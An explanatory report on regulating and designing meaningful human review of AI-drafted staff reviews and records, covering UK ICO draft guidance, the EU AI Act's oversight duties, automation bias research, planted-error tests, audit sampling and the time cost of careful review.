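Britain has replaced Article 22 with its own rules. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such a decision is usually still lawful, but the institution must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, and these matter more for care records than for most staff reviews.

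The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, says a reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, when the assessment can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and take account of the relevant data. The institution should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

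In its guidance, the ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews an automated clocking-in record and then warns an employee about lateness, which it counts as meaningful involvement. This is an easy case because the clock measures lateness directly. A manager who approves the statement that an employee "lacks initiative" has to judge whether the evidence supports it.

When the ICO questioned employers about recruitment software, most said that a person made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that many of those decisions were automated in practice. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the software has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The law can therefore treat two applicants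 for the same job differently, depending on how closely the manager looked at each.

The police have a parallel rule for decisions with adverse effects. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the official text, shows that this rule has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Britain's intelligence services have a looser rule, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision that someone approved without reviewing it would not count as entirely automated, because that person had the opportunity to reject it.

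The ICO's guidance is still a draft. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the regulator must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Until that code is in place, the draft shows how the regulator thinks, but courts don't have to take it into account.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose rather than by whether a person made the decision. Its high-risk category includes tools that score exams or evaluate workers' performance. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the employment rules also protect freelancers and platform workers. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* stated that a vendor can't escape the category just by requiring a person to review the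 output.

A vendor may qualify for an exemption if its software only improves work a person has already completed, so vendors have some reason to build tools that polish a manager's own evaluation. But the exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of someone's performance at work. A tool that reads an employee's messages and drafts a judgment would probably count as profiling, regardless of how its vendor describes it.

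The current oversight duty, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override the output. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the provision that requires employers and schools to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

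None of these duties applies yet to education or employment. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms the new date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

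| Condition | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent knowledge | Training in how the system works, but no need to know the person | Competence and training, but no need to know the person |
| Source material | The reviewer takes account of the data behind the decision | The reviewer can interpret the output, with no stated duty to read the source |
| Enough time | No minimum, but involvement must be active | No minimum, though "necessary support" could include time |
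| Power to reject without penalty | Authority to alter the decision | Authority, and the ability to override the output |

Both sets of rules are clearest about the power to reject, although neither mentions protection from a penalty. They are weakest on time and independent knowledge. A conscientious second-level manager who has never met the analyst could meet most of these requirements and still not know whether the analyst lacks initiative.

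### Recording a judgment first

An institution can meet more of the conditions by changing how people review drafts. The simplest change is to have the manager record a rating and a few reasons before the software shows its draft. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of research on AI-assisted decisions that lists delaying the AI's output as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias. Nobody seems to have tested this with staff reviews, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning and related research.

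Recording a rating before seeing the AI's draft also leaves evidence. If a manager enters a 3, reads the draft and signs a 2, the employer can ask whether the manager remembered some late reports or simply followed the software. Without the first rating, nobody would know the manager had changed their mind.

### Reasons and source links

A form that asks for a reason only when the manager rejects a draft makes approval easier. Requiring a reason for approval too would remove that difference, but the evidence for this is indirect. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the other half when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

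A similar exercise might therefore help managers reject bad drafts without making their decisions better on average. That could still be worthwhile for permanent records, where including a false remark about someone's character may do more harm than leaving out a true one. The form should ask for an observation, because otherwise managers can just type "accurate and fair". A manager who has to write "she twice asked for a brief" in support of "lacks initiative" may notice how weak the evidence is.

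Links to source passages make checking quicker, but people can use sources to confirm what they already believe. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research gave no overall advantage.

A link beside each sentence has the same weakness, since it takes the manager only to the evidence the software chose. The software should also highlight notes that the draft leaves out, so that the line about the other team's late figures would stand out.

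### Warning cues

The evidence for warning cues is better. In a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three other language models.

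Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could range from slight to substantial. The physicians saw both kinds of cue together, so the overall result doesn't show which one worked. The score also measures the quality of their reasoning, not the share of errors they caught.

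This method depends on other models being able to detect a bad recommendation. They can check a diagnosis against a great deal of medical knowledge, but they would have only the manager's notes for judging a remark about an employee's initiative. In the peer-review experiment, AI reviewers agreed with one another far more than with people, so a green light on a staff review might mean only that three models had made the same inference. Another risk is that managers will use the colours to decide whom to ignore, as the manager did in the ICO's recruitment case, where the colours rated the candidates rather than the software's advice. A warning such as "no note directly supports this sentence" would be safer than a colour because it would show the manager what to check.

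### Planted errors

Axon's Draft One can insert errors into its reports to make officers read them. In *Faster police reports, less paperwork*, Ryan Davis, a police lieutenant in Covina, California, says the errors are obvious and that officers must correct them before saving. The software's other main check, a minimum percentage of changed words, is easier to get around, since an officer can reword a few sentences without checking any of them.

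Planting an obvious error in a draft, such as an absurd sentence or the wrong name, shows whether the officer has looked at the page. But the officer can spot such an error while skimming, without opening the camera footage. To catch a plausible but false statement, the officer has to compare it with the footage or with an independent memory. An officer who knows that every draft contains a planted error may also stop looking after finding it.

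Suppose officers catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. A department that tests them by planting only obvious errors will record a catch rate of 95%. But if 90 of every 100 real errors are subtle, officers will catch 18 of those and nine or ten of the obvious ones, so their catch rate for real errors will be about 28%.

Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the software really makes, such as a trait the notes don't support or a missing explanation for a late report. The test also needs enough of them. If the catch rate is near 50%, the number needed to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

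n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

Here 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, 0.5 is both the expected catch rate and the expected miss rate, and 0.1 is the margin of error. A manager who writes 12 reviews a year, with an error planted in each, would need eight years to reach 96 errors. With 20 planted errors, the margin would be about plus or minus 22 points, so a score of 50% would be weak evidence of how well that manager catches errors. An organisation can pool results from many managers, but it would need about 96 errors of each kind to measure wrong dates, omissions and unsupported traits separately. It would need more if a few managers supplied most of the results, because one person's results tend to be alike.

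Subtle planted errors are also dangerous in live records because signers may miss them. The system must remove any that remain after sign-off, before anyone else can read the file. Even that may be too risky for a child's care record, and a council would do better to test staff on old cases with the names removed.

### Second readers and audits

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, with exceptions for police and border control. It has no such rule for evaluations. A second reader helps most by reading the source and recording a view before seeing the first signer's decision. Otherwise, the second reader must resist the influence of both a fluent draft and a colleague's approval. In the analyst's case, a second reader who didn't know her could notice that the notes never mention initiative,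 but only someone who had worked with her could say whether the remark was true anyway.

Auditing a sample costs less, but the ICO says in draft guidance that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient for meaningful involvement, because some decisions won't be checked. Audits are more useful for measuring how well signers perform. At the error rate estimated earlier, about 33 of every 1,000 signed records would have a serious error. A random audit of 50 records would find one or two of these on average, and would have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding none, even if the auditor recognised every error. An institution could find more by also checking the fastest approvals and the drafts that nobody edited. It should keep those results separate from the random audit's, since including them would exaggerate the overall error rate.

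### Does proper review use up the time saved?

Davis warns that time savings may shrink as departments require more oversight. In the Manchester trial, officers trained to verify their drafts saved no measurable time. To see how the saving can disappear, suppose a manager takes 45 minutes to write a review without AI.

| Step with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Gather the notes and write the prompt | 10 |
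| Record a rating and reasons before seeing the draft | 3 |
| Read 600 words | 2.5 |
| Check 12 claims at 45 seconds each | 9 |
| Correct the draft | 8 |
| Total | 32.5 |

Using AI saves the manager 12.5 minutes per review. A second reader who spends ten minutes on the review reduces the saving to 2.5 minutes. If the employer also audits one review in ten, at 30 minutes each, the audits add an average of three minutes per review, and the process takes slightly longer than writing without AI.

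This comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because reviews that people write alone also contain errors and would benefit from a second reader. An employer that already pays for a second reader shouldn't count that as a cost of using AI. Better drafts would take less time to correct, and a manager who dictates the judgments before the software writes the draft may have fewer claims to check. A reviewer who didn't see the employee's work would need much longer, because they would have to look up everything the manager remembers.

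If careful review uses up everything the software saves, an employer can still justify using it by showing that it produces better records than people write without it.
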